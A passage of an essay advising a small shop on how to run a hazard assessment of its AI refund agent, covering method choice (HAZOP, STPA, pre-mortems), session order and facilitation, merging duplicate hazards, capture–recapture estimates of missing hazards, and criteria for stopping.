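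HAZOP suits the shop because it knows exactly what a refund order should do and has only a few flows to examine. STPA would be better if the main worry were the people around the agent, such as who lowers the refund limit after Christmas, but the shop would probably have to hire a facilitator for it. As a compromise, the shop could run the HAZOP and spend one more hour on STPA's table of controllers and feedback. If it can spare only about 30 person-hours, it could keep Monday's two sessions and replace everything else with an afternoon of SWIFT.

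### Open questions first or structure first

De Jong would hold the open session first, because people who have just searched for failures struggle to think beyond the ones they found, while a team working through a grid covers the same cells whatever it did beforehand. If the structured session comes first, de Jong considers it crucial to use different people for the brainstorm. Thursday's outsiders can therefore come after the HAZOP, as long as nobody shows them the list. An early brainstorm may also save work, since the team can redesign the product before spending days analysing the old version.

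Experiments on priming support this order. According to *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, people who see example ideas often list as many of their own as people who see none, but their ideas are more alike. Adding more people to the group then helps less, and telling people not to copy the examples does not solve the problem. Fradera (2011), in *Stuck on your ideas*, describes a similar narrowing in people who hear other people's ideas.

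The argument for starting with a structured method is that people think of obvious ideas first and rarer ones later, as Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018) explain in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*. If a checklist already covered double refunds and leaked records, the developers could spend the open session on less obvious hazards. Paulus and colleagues also recommend dividing a problem into parts, because people then search each part more deeply.

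*Taking a Broad Perspective Before Brainstorming* (Deuja, Kohn and colleagues, 2014) reports three studies with mixed results for structure. Groups that first had to think up abstract categories did worse in the brainstorm that followed, but groups produced more ideas when they brainstormed one category at a time. Structure may therefore help when it divides up the search and hurt when it is a separate task beforehand. The kind of prompt also matters. *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* describes research suggesting that the effect of examples depends on their timing, form and specificity, so a general prompt such as "timing" may narrow people's thinking less than a specific one such as "double refund".

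None of these experiments tested the two orders on a hazard list. The shop should still begin with the open question, mainly because it takes little time and the shop loses nothing if the order turns out not to matter. Starting with a checklist would save little time, since the obvious items take up only the first few minutes of a silent list, and the HAZOP divides the problem into parts the next day anyway.

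There is also evidence for having people work alone before they meet. Knowledge at Wharton's *How group dynamics may be killing innovation* describes a study in which this produced about three times as many ideas as ordinary team brainstorming, and better top ideas. The order alone may matter less than that figure suggests, because among the people in *Hybrid Brainwriting* who alternated between working alone and in a group, those who started alone had only slightly more ideas. Paulus and colleagues also found that working alone after a group session helped considerably, so the shop could end the pre-mortem with five more minutes of silent writing.

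### Who runs the sessions and who attends

The facilitator should come from outside the team and have no stake in the launch date. De Jong prefers a safety analyst, who knows the difference between a hazard and its cause, and advises against having the project leader at the brainstorm. In Klein's pre-mortem, by contrast, the project manager reads out the first reason. As a compromise, the shop's manager could hand in a written list like everyone else and stay away while the facilitator reads out all the lists.

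The facilitator should also stop people from telling stories. Paulus and colleagues report that asking a group to keep suggestions short can greatly increase the number of ideas. Stories about past refunds may contain useful detail, though, so the facilitator can ask for them privately afterwards.

Anonymity makes it easier to write something awkward, but in a team of seven, everyone will guess who complained about the payment code. The facilitator can give each person a number, type up the lists and reword any item that identifies its author. If the facilitator alone knows who has each number, they can still ask person 4 what "refund bug" means.

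The people who operate the system or are affected by its mistakes know things that aren't in the design. The warehouse worker who scans returned parcels should join the HAZOP for the hour on record lookups, because the developers may not know that the scanner counts parcels instead of items. At least one of the two customers should be someone whose refund the agent refused, because the marketing department will probably pick two satisfied customers if it makes the choice.

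### Merging duplicates without losing causes

By Friday, the shop might have 120 items, many of them duplicates. Caseley and colleagues sorted their comparisons of the two military contractors' lists into four classes: the same wording, different wording with clearly the same meaning, one item that corresponds to several, and no match.

Even items that seem to mean the same thing can cover different hazards. One contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". The first is about the operator's hearing, but the second could also mean that the noise reveals the vehicle's position to an enemy. Deleting the second item as a duplicate might remove a deadly hazard from the list.

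The two colleagues who merge the shop's items could follow these rules:

1. Give each hazard one entry and list its causes underneath.
2. Merge two causes only if the same fix would deal with both.
3. Keep the original wording and the authors' numbers.
4. Merge separately, then discuss the differences, and keep both items if the doubt remains.

For example, "the agent refunds the same order twice" gets one entry. A slow payment confirmation and a customer who writes from two e-mail accounts are separate causes, because a faster confirmation would not prevent duplicate refunds caused by the second account. The team should see the merged list before anyone rates it, so that contributors can object if their item has lost its meaning.

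### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called capture–recapture, to hazard lists.

Suppose that two separate teams study the shop's agent. Team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 30, with 12 in common. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40 hazards, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 hazards are 30% of the total, which must be 100. In general,

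estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards in common

The result depends heavily on the number in common:

| In common | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 62 | 88 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

With 20 in common, the teams have found fewer hazards than with 12, but their list looks much more complete.

This can easily mislead the shop. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but both teams have read the same incident reports and used the same diagram, so they think of many of the same things. They share 20 hazards instead of 12, although neither team has become better at finding them. The shop then believes it is missing 10 hazards when it is missing 50.

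Differences in difficulty have the same effect, even if the teams work independently. Suppose that 40 of the 100 hazards are easy to find and 60 are hard. Team A finds 32 easy hazards and 8 hard ones, and team B finds 24 easy and 6 hard. By chance, they will share about 19 easy hazards and one hard one, or 20 in total, so the estimate is again 60. The teams have missed 50 hazards, about 47 of them hard.

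Teams that look for different things find too few of the same hazards, which pushes up the estimate of the total. The shop should therefore not apply the formula to the HAZOP and the outsiders' role-play. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) advise against pairing people who share a specialism or who look for different faults.

Mistakes in matching items between the lists also affect the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows algebraically that, in the simple case where one list is complete, the estimate is twice the true number if only half of the items on the other list are correctly matched to it. At the shop, overlooking four of the 12 shared hazards would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

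### How the estimates have performed

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after people inspect a document. In 1997, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. Professionals at NASA had inspected specifications for satellite software, a cash machine and a parking garage. The researchers grouped these inspectors in every possible combination and compared the estimates with the known number of defects.

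The estimates were usually too low. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, the median error was more than 27%. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommended one of these, called the jackknife, as do most of the later evaluations reviewed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The review also found that more experience of using the method in practice was needed.

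El Emam and Laitenberger were more hopeful about two inspectors. They simulated 48 situations and tested whether the estimates led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. The best formula was Chapman's, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives about 97 and 60 for the shop's two main cases, and it still gives an estimate when the lists have nothing in common. Decisions based on it were generally better than never reinspecting, but often fewer than 70% of them were right.

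Researchers disagree about whether past results can correct the underestimate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that a correction based on experience improved the estimates. In *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), Briand and colleagues later tried to calibrate their models on earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to the approach, which their data confirmed. Either way, the shop has no earlier assessments to calibrate with.

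It does have seven silent lists from Monday, which can stand in for seven inspectors at no extra cost. In its simplest form, the jackknife is

estimated total = *D* + *f* × (*k* − 1) / *k*

where *D* is the number of different hazards listed, *f* is the number that only one person listed, and *k* is the number of people. If the seven people list 20 different hazards, seven of which only one person named, the estimate is 20 + 7 × 6/7 = 26. But this formula can never give twice the length of the list, so if the team has missed more than half of the hazards, the estimate will certainly be too low.

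Hazards are also harder to count than defects. Excluding optional features, the two lists at the midpoint of the contractors' project contained 56 different hazards, and Caseley and colleagues estimated a total of about 68. At the end, the estimate was 47, fewer than the contractors had already listed between them. The estimate may have dropped because the lists were more mature or because the auditor had changed. The shop should therefore keep looking if the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it is low.

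### When to stop

A team's feeling that it has run out of ideas is a poor reason to stop, because people are often only stuck on one type of hazard. The shop could stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. The team has considered every cell of the grid and written down a reason for each one it skipped.
2. The last two sessions, with different people or methods, added no hazard that an independent reviewer considers serious.
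3. The team has found most of the hazards on a list that the facilitator prepared beforehand and kept hidden.
4. The overlap between separate lists does not suggest that many hazards are missing.

These rules are a matter of judgement, and nobody has tested them together. The third builds on de Jong's advice to check whether a brainstorm has found the hazards that the moderator already knew from databases and earlier studies. Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because the hazards in incident databases may be the ones that everybody thinks of. Engineers had a similar problem when they planted artificial defects in software to see how many of the defects testers would find. Briand and colleagues recount that planted defects may be much easier to find than real ones.

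The shop may also have to pause earlier. If Monday's sessions show that the agent can empty the shop's account overnight, the developers should fix that before they spend two days on a HAZOP of a design that is about to change. Once the list is finished, the shop should reopen it when the supplier changes the model, when managers raise the refund limit, and after any incident that was not on it.

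### Signs of a poor exercise

A list can meet all four conditions and still be poor if people were careful about what they said. If the organiser sorts the causes by who is to blame and none falls under the company's own management, they should ask again, preferably without the managers. If no item would embarrass anyone, people have probably held something back. For example, "the team skipped its tests of orders with several items" would embarrass the developers, and "managers brought the launch forward" would embarrass their bosses.

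De Jong adds two warning signs from experience in air traffic control. At least half of the hazards usually involve human operators, so a much lower share suggests that the team concentrated on the technology. Only one of the nine items on the developers' first list mentions an employee. The second sign is that nothing on the list surprised the facilitator, which may mean the facilitator steered the session too firmly. A lack of surprises matters less if the product is a small change to a thoroughly studied one.

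The shop should worry most if the design stays the same after the assessment. It is more likely that the items were too vague to act on, or that the managers had already settled the launch date, than that the team examined a new agent for a week and found nothing worth changing, though that might occasionally happen. The shop can reduce this risk by holding the assessment while there is still time to change the agent, and by assigning each serious hazard to a named person with the authority to delay the launch.
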